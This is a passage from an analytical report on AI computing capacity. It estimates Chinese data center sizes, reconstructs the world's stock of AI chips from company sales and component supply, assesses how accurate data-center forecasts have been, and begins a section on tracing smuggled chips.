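The chips' actual performance is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether Chinese chips perform as their makers promise. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on computing hardware, cites a report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found the 910C had 60% of an H100's inference performance. At that rate, the 105,000 910Cs would do the work of 63,000 H100s, not 79,800. Corrections like this would widen the gap with Colossus 2.

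Horinger therefore probably has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity, though the 90% interval extends to about 12%. It is much more certain that Horinger is several times smaller. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when a building now under construction should open (the top of today's interval is coincidentally the same number). One report mentions as many as 50 buildings in a later phase, but nobody has confirmed this.

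### Whether China has larger sites

Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 shows how far China is behind only if Horinger is among China's largest sites. Cottier and Bye searched the main data center hubs and reviewed several top contenders in depth. They found two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: a Huawei campus in Wuhu and a campus owned by the data center operator VNET in Ulanqab, which is also in Inner Mongolia.

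Ulanqab may be more than "slightly" larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) gives it 123,000 H100e, about 50% more than Horinger, and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. The estimates are uncertain enough that Horinger could be the larger site today, but Ulanqab matters more for the size of the gap over the next few years. Epoch AI is also less sure about Ulanqab, saying only that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. It assumes 910Cs at both sites but estimates roughly 15% more H100e per megawatt at Ulanqab than in Horinger's newest building, so some other assumption must differ.

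China may have other large AI data centers that outsiders haven't found or have taken for ordinary ones. Hanso (2025) reports in *More than Meets the AI* that China had 633 large and hyperscale data centers in 2023, far more than anyone can study roof by roof. ChinaTalk's estimates add up to about 1.8 million H100e inside China, including smuggled chips. Horinger and Ulanqab together would hold only about a ninth of that, which leaves more than enough chips for an unidentified site two or three times the size of Horinger.

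China is unlikely to have a hidden data center as large as Colossus 2. All the 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 add up to about 890,000 H100e, less than Colossus 2 alone. A Chinese equivalent would need all of those chips and a large number of others. At Horinger's efficiency, it would also need around 2.4 gigawatts of IT power and enough cooling for that load. This conclusion depends on the sales estimates, but they would have to be badly wrong to overturn it.

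New sites will change the ranking. According to TechNode (2026), which cites Bloomberg, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger's next building implies a little under 0.5 H100e per chip, so the installation would have about 78,000 H100e, close to what Horinger has now. The whole project is supposed to reach gigawatt scale, at a pace that depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

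New designs could also make AI buildings harder to recognize. Yicai Global's *China's Huawei Debuts World's First 3D Data Center Architecture* (2026) describes a design Huawei presented in September 2026, with the cooling in the bottom layer and the computers above it. The heat would still have to leave the building somewhere, but an analyst who ruled out every building with a bare roof, a method that worked for Horinger's North zone, might wrongly rule out one of these.

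### Counting Chinese systems from documents

Earlier work on China relied on written sources. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, which Epoch AI maintains as its GPU clusters dataset. The researchers ran automated Google searches, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked the candidates by hand. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

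This dataset could include only systems that somebody had written about, and Chinese announcements often left out the type and number of chips. Some gave performance without stating the numerical precision, which can easily change the figure by a factor of two. Others gave one total for a computing zone with several separate campuses. For example, Global Times reported in 2023 that the Horinger cluster could hold about 950,000 servers, but that figure covers the whole cluster and doesn't show how many servers, if any, contain AI chips.

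Chinese owners also had reasons to say less. Pilz and colleagues write that announcements of Chinese supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led to American sanctions, and that China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the main public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. The number of Chinese systems the researchers could add to their dataset fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024.

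They found 110,000 H100e in all of China as of March 2025. By comparing their data with a market research firm's estimate of China's total, they concluded that they had captured 10–20% of Chinese capacity, similar to their coverage of the United States. But the dataset contained none of the roughly one million H20s Nvidia had sold, and fewer than 1.5% of the A800s and H800s, two earlier Nvidia chips for the Chinese market. Because of these gaps, the dataset can't show which Chinese site is the largest, though it can give a rough idea of a country's share.

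Strider, an intelligence company, and SCSP, a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness, published a map of Chinese AI data centers (Strider and SCSP, 2025). The map draws on Strider's proprietary records, which outsiders can't inspect.

Pilz and colleagues also redacted their method for finding Chinese systems and left out details that would identify those systems, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or turned into malware. Researchers can ask for the method, but readers can't repeat the search from the paper alone. Cottier and Bye, by contrast, named the campus, published annotated images of its roofs and linked to a spreadsheet of their calculations. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the work has since moved to the satellite-based database. Epoch AI last updated the GPU clusters dataset in March 2026 and the satellite-based database in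 late November.

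## Estimating the world's stock of AI chips from sales figures

Epoch AI checked its Horinger estimate against Huawei's total sales. It makes similar sales estimates for the other main chip designers, and adding them all together gives a world total that hardly depends on observing data centers. Most of the evidence comes from company accounts. Nvidia's accounts matter most because its chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

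### Nvidia: from revenue to chips

Every quarter Nvidia reports how much its data center business earned from computing and how much from networking. Computing brought in $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended on January 26, 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of computing revenue is from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. It divides the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and then calculates:

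Chips sold = computing revenue × hardware share × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price

For one quarter Nvidia disclosed the revenue of a whole chip generation, which makes the calculation easy to follow. Blackwell, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation, earned $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for a Blackwell B200, or about $37,000 in the middle:

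$11 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 297,000 chips

Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales within each one. In this case 65 of the 91 days fell in 2024:

297,000 × 65 ÷ 91 ≈ 212,000 chips

The published estimate for the last quarter of 2024 is 201,000 B200s, about 5% lower. The full model uses ranges for its inputs and removes software and cloud revenue, which probably explains the difference. Varying the prices and revenue splits in a simulation gives a 90% interval of 172,000 to 235,000. The table shows Epoch AI's results for all the Nvidia chips it counted in that quarter.

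| Chip | Assumed price | Chips sold | 90% interval | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $25,000–32,000 | 681,000 | 580,000–797,000 | 681,000 H100e |
| B200 | $33,000–42,000 | 201,000 | 172,000–235,000 | 508,000 H100e |
| H20 | $10,000–15,000 | 325,000 | 251,000–424,000 | 49,000 H100e |

The H20, a weakened chip made for China, accounted for 27% of the chips but only 4% of the computing capacity. An error in the split between chip models can therefore distort the capacity estimate more than an error of the same size in the number of chips.

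Prices are probably the weakest input. Nvidia doesn't publish them, and reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000. For some of these, it's unclear whether the price is for a bare chip or a chip's share of a complete server. Nvidia sells both, so its revenue per chip is somewhat higher than the price of a bare chip. If Epoch AI's prices are 10% too high, its chip counts are about 10% too low, and adding up more quarters doesn't reduce that error.

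Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a check on such estimates in late 2025. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, not counting China. Each Blackwell package contains two large pieces of silicon, and a note on Huang's slide shows that he counted each piece as a GPU. The 6 million Blackwell GPUs are therefore 3 million by the usual count, which treats each package as one GPU.

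Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips for the same period. Converted to H100e, its total is about 7% below Huang's. Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices partly in response to Huang's figures, so the close match for Hopper is weaker evidence that the model is accurate. Huang also said that the 4 million Hopper chips brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to Hopper, which at $25,000 each would mean 5 million chips, and Huang is unlikely to have rounded 5 million down to 4 million. The Blackwell estimate is a better test, and it is about 15% too low. Perhaps the assumed prices are too high, or the model assigns some Blackwell revenue to Hopper.

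### Google, Amazon and the other makers

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns Google's designs into finished chips and sells them to Google, so Epoch AI looks for Google's spending in Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 fiscal year. Custom processors made up about 65% of that, and Google bought roughly 90% of them:

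$20 billion × 0.65 × 0.9 ≈ $11.7 billion

The price is also secret. Epoch AI estimates it by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly and then allowing for Broadcom's profit:

Price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make. At a 60% gross margin, it would sell for $12,500, close to Epoch AI's middle estimate of $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

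Epoch AI also has to work out which TPUs Google bought, mainly by talking to experts and following product launches. Spent entirely on the TPUv6e, at about $4,100 each, $11.7 billion would buy 2.9 million chips. The same money would buy just under a million TPUv7s. But a TPUv7 is about 2.5 times as powerful, so the difference in capacity would be only about 15%. Confusing these two generations would ruin the chip count and do much less harm to the capacity estimate. (The older TPUv5p provides less than half as much computing per dollar, so mistakes about its share are more serious.)

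Amazon is harder still because it designs its own Trainium chips and uses them in its own data centers. You and colleagues started with two campuses that serve Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. They estimated from satellite images and Amazon's statements that these had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, and assumed that this was about half of all the Trainium2s in use:

1.3 million ÷ 0.5 = 2.6 million

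They rounded this to 2.5 million and gave a range of 2 to 3 million. The Anthropic sites' share of the total was an educated guess. Amazon had reported that revenue from renting out Trainium2s grew 150% in a single quarter, while those sites were opening, which suggested that their share was large. But the evidence fit a share of 50% as well as one of 80%. Amazon later disclosed that 1.4 million Trainium2s had "landed," which could mean either delivered or running. Epoch AI adopted that figure in March 2026.

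AMD doesn't report its AI chip revenue separately, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. For the second quarter of 2025, it assumed that AI chips made up 25–40% of AMD's $3.24 billion in data center revenue, or $0.8 to $1.3 billion. This wide range doesn't yet include uncertainty about chip prices.

Epoch AI combines outside estimates for Huawei, which for 2025 ranged from 200,000 Ascend chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). It mostly followed SemiAnalysis because that work was the most detailed, and arrived at 530,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C, or about 385,000 H100e in total, which is well below that interval. So the interval looks too narrow, and Epoch AI itself warns against taking its ranges for Huawei's chip counts too literally.

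Sales by Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, are much easier to estimate because its annual report gives a unit count. The estimate is one of the best documented in the database, though also one of the least important. Cambricon sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips with a combined capacity of about 29,000 H100e.

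The total leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, as well as those of Intel and several startups. Epoch AI thinks the missing makers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

### When two estimates depend on each other

The original estimate of Trainium sales was based on data centers, but Epoch AI often infers a data center's chips from sales, so the reasoning can become circular. If analysts overestimate the number of chips at the Indiana campus, their total for Amazon will also be too high, which makes the Indiana figure look plausible. The two databases would then agree even though both were wrong. Amazon's disclosure removed this circularity from the Trainium estimate.

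The figures for xAI still carry some of this risk, because they come from Epoch AI's analysis of xAI's sites, which had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. An error in that analysis would have little effect on the world total, because the number of Nvidia chips comes from Nvidia's revenue. But it would make xAI's share of those chips too high or too low, and the other buyers' combined share would be off by the same amount in the opposite direction.

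### Checking the total against memory and packaging

An AI chip needs advanced silicon, fast memory and special packaging that joins them. Chip designers buy these from a few suppliers, so an analyst can check whether the suppliers made enough for the number of chips estimated from sales. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this cross-check among the uses of its components database.

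For packaging, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does on round wafers, the calculation is:

Packaging wafers needed = number of chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share that survive packaging)

Epoch AI assumes that chips are packaged about eight weeks before they are sold, so it assigns two-thirds of each quarter's packaging to the quarter before. It also adds chips that makers produced but couldn't sell, because these used memory and packaging but don't appear in sales figures. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI converts to between 600,000 and 700,000 chips.

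Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90% of the world's fast memory in 2025 and 87% of TSMC's capacity for this type of packaging. The sales model therefore can't have overstated all four designers' chips by more than about 15%, or they would have needed more packaging than TSMC could provide. This limit is approximate, since TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity and the estimates come from industry reports. The supply of silicon wafers adds almost no further limit, because the four designers used only about 10% of the advanced wafers and could have made many times as many chips without running out.

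The check is also poor at catching a mistake about one of the smaller makers. Amazon's chips used about 6% of the memory in 2025. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon received 2 million Trainium2s that year, rather than 1.1 million. With the higher figure, the four designers would have used about 95% of the memory, so the check would not have caught the mistake.

An undercount is harder to detect because it only leaves more of the supply unexplained, which can have other causes. In the last quarter of 2024, for example, the four designers accounted for only 64% of the memory. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling it before American export restrictions took effect at the end of December, which probably explains much of the rest.

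The components database takes its chip counts from the sales database, so only its supply figures are new evidence. Still, those figures come from different companies' accounts and from industry reports, and they could have revealed a large error in the sales model but did not.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half. This share appears to include chips they buy through server makers. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide the revenue among the companies and compares the result with their capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. Epoch AI raised it to about 13% for 2025 because, at 11%, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's spending during an AI building boom, which it found implausible. It assigns 21% to Microsoft,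 about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle.

Large buyers pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is a little higher than their share of the revenue. If these buyers account for a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, Epoch AI multiplies their chip counts by:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If buyers making up half the market get a discount of 5–10%, correcting for it adds 3–6% to the estimate. This is much smaller than the uncertainty about each big company's share of Nvidia's sales.

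CoreWeave publishes enough for a more direct estimate. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs, nearly all of them H100s or H200s, and 290 megawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI takes to be IT power:

290,000,000 watts ÷ 197,000 ≈ 1,472 watts per GPU

Epoch AI's method for data centers gives 1,454 watts. This is good evidence for its server and network overheads, at least for H100s, because both the chip count and the power came from CoreWeave. For 2025, CoreWeave gave only its power capacity, so Epoch AI assumed the company bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. It estimated CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of the year, including chips not yet installed in a data center.

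Roughly a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia's chips belongs to other buyers, and Epoch AI knows of no complete breakdown of this share. Many of these buyers are smaller cloud companies, and some are part of projects backed by governments outside the United States. Epoch AI lists chips smuggled into China as a separate ownership category, but they don't add to the world total because Nvidia had already counted them as sold to someone else.

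Google used to own every TPU, so analysts could attribute them all to Google. They can no longer do this for new TPUs, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom. Broadcom said in March 2026 that it was off to a good start on one gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic that year, which would be about 600,000 TPUv7s at around 1,700 watts of IT power per chip.

Epoch AI tracks who uses the chips in a separate database. Oracle bought a little over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025, and about half went to Abilene for OpenAI. The ownership figures don't show how much of Oracle's remaining capacity OpenAI rents, so Epoch AI needs evidence from the developers.

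### Old chips, idle chips and chips counted twice

Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have broken down or been retired. This has had little effect on the total so far because sales have grown so fast. The 2022 and 2023 sales in its database add up to about 1.6 million H100e. Even if none of those chips still worked, the total at the end of 2025 would be only about 8% lower. Retirements will matter more if growth slows and the large purchases of 2024 and 2025 begin to wear out.

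The delay between sale and installation has a larger effect, since a delay of even three months means about a fifth of the total is not yet running. For CoreWeave, Epoch AI assumes that the delay had shrunk to about five weeks by the end of 2025, partly because leaving billions of dollars' worth of chips in storage would be very expensive.

The sales total also leaves out unsold chips. According to Epoch AI, Reuters reported that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in inventory at the end of 2025. Counting them would raise the estimate of the world's stock by 3–4%, although none of them were in use.

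Chips are easily counted twice when several companies have a claim on the same machine. Nvidia's cloud business, for instance, runs mostly on chips that Nvidia sold to other cloud companies and then rents back, so listing it as another owner would count those chips twice. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm's publishing arm, avoids a similar problem by counting each cluster under its operator and not again under its tenants. It also counts 72 GPUs in one of Nvidia's large Blackwell racks, compared with 144 under Huang's way of counting.

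### The latest totals

The public series began on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The first total was more than 15 million H100e, but it included Nvidia figures only through October 2025. Epoch AI later estimated the total at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than half of it sold that year.

Epoch AI last updated the sales database on November 24, 2026. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an October analysis by Josh You, found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. In January, Epoch AI had estimated growth of 3.3-fold per year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The newer figure is lower mainly because it leaves out the surge of 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT.

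Both rates describe new sales, and the total stock can grow at a different rate. If companies bought 2.5 times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2025, they would add at least 25 million H100e and bring the total to around 45 million by the end of the year. This is a rough extrapolation from the published growth rate, and a shortage of memory or packaging could easily make it too high.

TPU shipments have recently grown much faster than that. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, also by Josh You, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. The number of chips shipped rose by about 65% in one quarter, and their combined capacity doubled because the newer chips are more powerful. Broadcom shipped nearly as much TPU capacity in that quarter as in the first ten months of 2025.

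## How accurate the data-center and chip estimates have been

Epoch AI has been better at estimating how large a known data center is than when it will open. In November 2025, it predicted the month when each of five American sites would pass 1 gigawatt of total power. By its own later estimates, all five sites missed their predicted months. Its data-center database also leaves out roughly half of the world's AI computing capacity.

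### The size of a known site

Equipment specifications allow an error of a factor of two either way, but Epoch AI also gives narrower error figures for its power estimates. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had only some other reference value, such as an IT power calculated from a known number of chips, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of that value. Overall, it expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which means 71 to 140 megawatts for a site estimated at 100 megawatts.

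The evidence for these figures is thin. Two exact matches are too few to show much, and they concern cooling capacity, so they don't test the further step of estimating IT power. Epoch AI also found larger errors at first and then tuned the model, partly on the reference data. An older Epoch AI page put the errors at a factor of 1.5 or less, while 77% corresponds to a factor of 1.3. A close fit to the data used for tuning doesn't show that the model is any more accurate for other buildings. A fairer test would use sites that were not used in the tuning.

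The reference values have errors too. For Omaha, probably one of the two exact matches, the "true" capacity comes from the water flow listed in a permit and an assumption about how much the towers cool the water. The factor of 1.4 is therefore closer to an informed judgment than a measured error rate.

Later company disclosures are a better check. SpaceX provided a detailed one in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It describes two clusters of about 110,000 Nvidia processors each at Colossus 2, with 210 and 220 megawatts of "compute power," and a next phase of more than 400 megawatts. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the analysts take this to mean the AI servers alone and add 14% for other computing equipment:

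(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 ≈ 946 megawatts

The cooling equipment at the site in June 2026 could support about 850 megawatts, 10% less than the company's figure, and the power supply could support about 900. The agreement is good, but the analysts knew the company's figure when they made the comparison. The images also showed roughly enough cooling for the expansion but did not show whether the chips were in place.

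The filing also supports Epoch AI over Elon Musk, who claimed in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI answered that the site had too little cooling to run the advertised 550,000 chips at full power, even in winter. The site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026). The first two clusters in the S-1 total about 220,000 chips, so Musk's claim was far too high.

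Other disclosures fit the estimates but test them less. Until October 2026, Epoch AI projected 843 megawatts for the finished Abilene campus. It then lowered this to 824, in line with Oracle's figure for the first six buildings. The correction was only 2%, but Epoch AI already had Crusoe's figure for each building. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running at the company's New Carlisle campus in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* treats this as confirming the estimate for the first seven buildings. The chip count doesn't test the cooling model, which doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings.

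Estimates in H100e can be much further off than estimates in megawatts. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its figure for Huawei's Wuhu campus from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e but changed the power only from 199 to 197 megawatts. According to *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's automatic log, the analysts had replaced most of the assumed Ascend 910Cs with a mix of chips that provides less computing per megawatt, including about 84,000 Nvidia H20s. Wuhu still has more power than Horinger, but about a third less computing capacity. A week earlier, Epoch AI had cut its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids, in Iowa, from 3.7 to 2.3 million H100e after changing its assumptions about the chips there.

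### Missing sites

Coverage depends on two estimates, one from the data centers and one from chip sales:

Coverage = capacity running at tracked sites ÷ capacity of all AI chips in use

When Epoch AI's database started in November 2025, it covered 13 sites with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, compared with roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. That is a 17% share, which Epoch AI gave as about 15%. By December 3, 2026, its estimate of the share had risen to 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

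The increase is mostly because the database grew to 99 sites, but the definition also changed. The first calculation divided by all delivered chips, including those not yet installed, while the second divides by the chips in use. If a fifth of the delivered chips were not yet running, the original 17% would have been 21% under the newer definition.

Any error in the chip total carries over into the coverage figure. If the total is 10% too high, coverage is 51% rather than 46%. The estimates for individual sites add their own errors, which won't average out if the same model is too high or too low everywhere. These errors make the interval wide. At one end, Epoch AI has missed about a fifth of the world's capacity, and at the other, more than two-thirds.

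Some data centers outside the database are already known. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives an inclusion threshold of roughly 100 megawatts of IT power at full size, or less outside the United States. Epoch AI also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. Small sites are harder to find and could add up to a lot of capacity, so 46% coverage doesn't mean that half of the largest sites are unknown. A large site could still be unknown, because the calculation gives only the total that is missing.

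### Opening dates

The table compares Epoch AI's November 2025 forecasts with its later estimates. The later estimates are IT power multiplied by Epoch AI's usual peak PUE, which is 1.2 for the Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites and 1.4 for the other two.

| Site | Forecast to pass 1 GW | Later estimate of total power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.1 GW from March 23, 2026 | About 2 months late |
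| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.3 GW from June 15, 2026 | About 4 months late |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 0.8 GW from June 14, 2026 | Not reached |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.8 GW in late November 2026 | At least 6 months late |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 1.2 GW from November 1, 2026 | About 4 months late |

Atlanta and Prometheus would still be below 1 gigawatt at a peak PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI had called Atlanta a borderline case. Its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* no longer projects any growth there, so the forecast for Atlanta was wrong about the size as well as the date.

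Part of Meta's shortfall comes from a correction. In April 2026, Epoch AI learned from an industry expert that five of the Prometheus buildings didn't hold the H100s it had assigned to them and that another wasn't for AI. Correcting this reduced the planned capacity from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100e. But the remaining buildings were also late. Epoch AI's chart from around June 2026 showed Prometheus reaching 1 million H100e by October 1, but in late November Epoch AI estimated its capacity at 770,000.

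Five sites are a small sample, and they were among the most ambitious projects in the country. Still, the errors all went in the same direction, which suggests that the forecasts were too optimistic. Epoch AI forecast the eventual size of Colossus 2 more accurately. It forecast 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and its late-November estimate was 1.475 million.

Most of the "actual" dates in the table are estimates too. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. For the New Carlisle buildings that opened in March, it based the date on how long similar buildings had taken. The next two buildings there were due on June 21. Epoch AI moved that date to October 19 after an image from June 3 showed unfinished generators and cooling equipment, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the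 new date was right.

The evidence for Abilene is stronger. The six buildings that Oracle had delivered by September 10 need about 865 megawatts, so the campus could not have passed 1 gigawatt in July. The November date for the last two buildings is less certain, because Oracle gave no date and Epoch AI estimated it from how long an earlier building had taken.

A wrong opening date can also cause a large error in the estimate of a site's current capacity. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that Abilene was running at 0.6 gigawatts, with four buildings operating. Five days later, Epoch AI cut those figures to about 0.3 gigawatts and two buildings because of a post from Oracle, though its estimate of each building's size had hardly changed.

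Forecasts can be hard to score when sources disagree about when a site opened, as they do for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI expected the first phase to open in March 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now dates the opening to April 16, based on a post by Microsoft. But *Microsoft's First Data Center at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin Campus Now Operational* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the site's status was unclear in April and that Microsoft confirmed full operation only on June 23. The forecast was either a few weeks or about three months too early. Microsoft said the site was ahead of schedule, according to w.media's *Microsoft's US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026).

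The forecast for the whole Wisconsin campus has slipped further, from September 2027 to May 2028. Microsoft had paused the second phase ten months before Epoch AI published the September 2027 date. By May 2026 crews had replaced the ground preparation for the original design with a layout for nine new buildings. For its new date, Epoch AI assumes that these will take two years to build. Satellite images could reveal the redesign only after work on it had begun.

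Delays are common elsewhere as well. SynMax, which sells construction forecasts based on satellite images, checked 168 data center projects that its data partner, IIR Energy, listed as of September 2025 as due to open by the end of June 2026. According to SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, the projects had a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, and only 5.5 gigawatts opened on time.

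About 10 gigawatts still opened in the period, because roughly half of the new capacity came from projects added to the list later. Adding up the September list would have given nearly the correct total, but the projects behind it were largely the wrong ones.

SynMax's forecasts were most useful for identifying implausibly early completion dates. Twelve projects had reported dates earlier than the earliest date SynMax considered plausible, and 11 of them slipped. The forecasts were less reliable when the reported date was only earlier than SynMax's middle estimate. SynMax counted 66 of 100 such projects as correctly identified. SynMax designed this test of its own product, but few other forecasters have published any test.

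### Mistakes found later

Epoch AI's first estimate for Fairwater, 1.5 gigawatts, was about four times the 369 megawatts it now gives for the first building, so the mix-up over the cooling equipment was easy to notice. An estimate that was off by 30% would have looked reasonable, so the errors Epoch AI has caught are probably not typical of those that remain.

Epoch AI counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice in its chip ownership figures because it had not subtracted them from the category for all other buyers. The error inflated the total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, until Epoch AI corrected it on April 15, 2026. The separate sales database had the right total, so comparing the two would have exposed the mistake.

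The chart data from about June 2026 contained a smaller error, a duplicate entry for Google Omaha named "TEST for cooling quantities." Anyone who added up the rows would have counted Omaha twice.

The clearest error in Epoch AI's chip sales estimates was for Amazon's Trainium2. The original estimate was almost 80% above the number Amazon later disclosed, which was well outside Epoch's published range. Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's total was within about 7% of Jensen Huang's figures.

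### Where trackers disagree

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis ranked the largest sites differently at the start of 2026. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis put Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus in the top two places and New Carlisle fourth, while Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first to reach 1 gigawatt. Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. SemiAnalysis combines campuses linked by fast networks, while Epoch AI's 10-kilometer rule usually keeps them separate. Only about half of the 1 gigawatt SemiAnalysis gives for Columbus is for AI.

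Combining the campuses would not reverse Epoch AI's order. Its January 2026 figures for Omaha, nearby Papillion and Council Bluffs total about 237,000 H100e, half of New Carlisle's 471,000. Counting ordinary cloud computing probably explains some of the remaining difference. Google's older chips also provide less computing per megawatt, which makes its sites look larger in a ranking by power.

Small differences in these rankings mean little. In early November 2026, Epoch AI estimated New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 at 946 and Abilene at 824. If each figure could be off by a factor of 1.4, any of the three might have been the largest. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and ranked it first.

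A dispute about construction delays was also largely about what to count. Bloomberg, using data from the research firm Sightline Climate, reported in April 2026 that American developers expected to open about 12 gigawatts that year but had only 5 under construction. Other outlets turned this into a claim that half of the planned capacity faced delay or cancellation. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) replied that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. They argued that many of the delayed projects were speculative announcements that nobody should have expected to open in 2026.

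Their criticism of the 5-gigawatt figure is persuasive if their count is right, but the data behind that count are in a product they sell. They also point out that SemiAnalysis's forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. That stability doesn't show that the forecast was accurate, because the year was only half over and, as SynMax's results show, a total can hold steady while some projects slip and others take their place.

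The sharpest disagreement about a single site is over the timing of the Stargate campus in New Mexico. Oracle said in June 2026 that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* gives the end of 2028 for the completion of all 1,750 megawatts of IT power, which is the date in a stormwater permit plus a year for caution. SemiAnalysis does not expect even the first power until 2029. It bases that date on the gas pipeline that the campus needs, which federal regulators placed under a full review in May. Images of the construction site alone would show steady progress and no sign of the pipeline problem.

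## How reporters and researchers trace smuggled chips

Nvidia's accounts can't show how many of its chips end up in China illegally, because they record each of those chips as a sale to someone else. Investigators have to trace the chips after that sale. Reporters have questioned sellers in China and obtained contracts, while researchers have searched procurement notices and trade data. They have found plenty of evidence of diversion, the movement of chips out of a lawful supply chain to a buyer barred from receiving them. But their totals range from 56 chips to more than $1 billion worth, mostly because they looked at different parts of the trade.

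### Asking the sellers

China doesn't treat the sale of restricted chips as a crime, so sellers advertise openly and reporters can ask them for prices. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips online and contacted 25 of them, according to Information World Watch's *Underground Network* (2024), a repost of the article. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that said they sold the chips and spoke to 11, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Many sellers probably appear in both counts, so adding the two would count those sellers twice.

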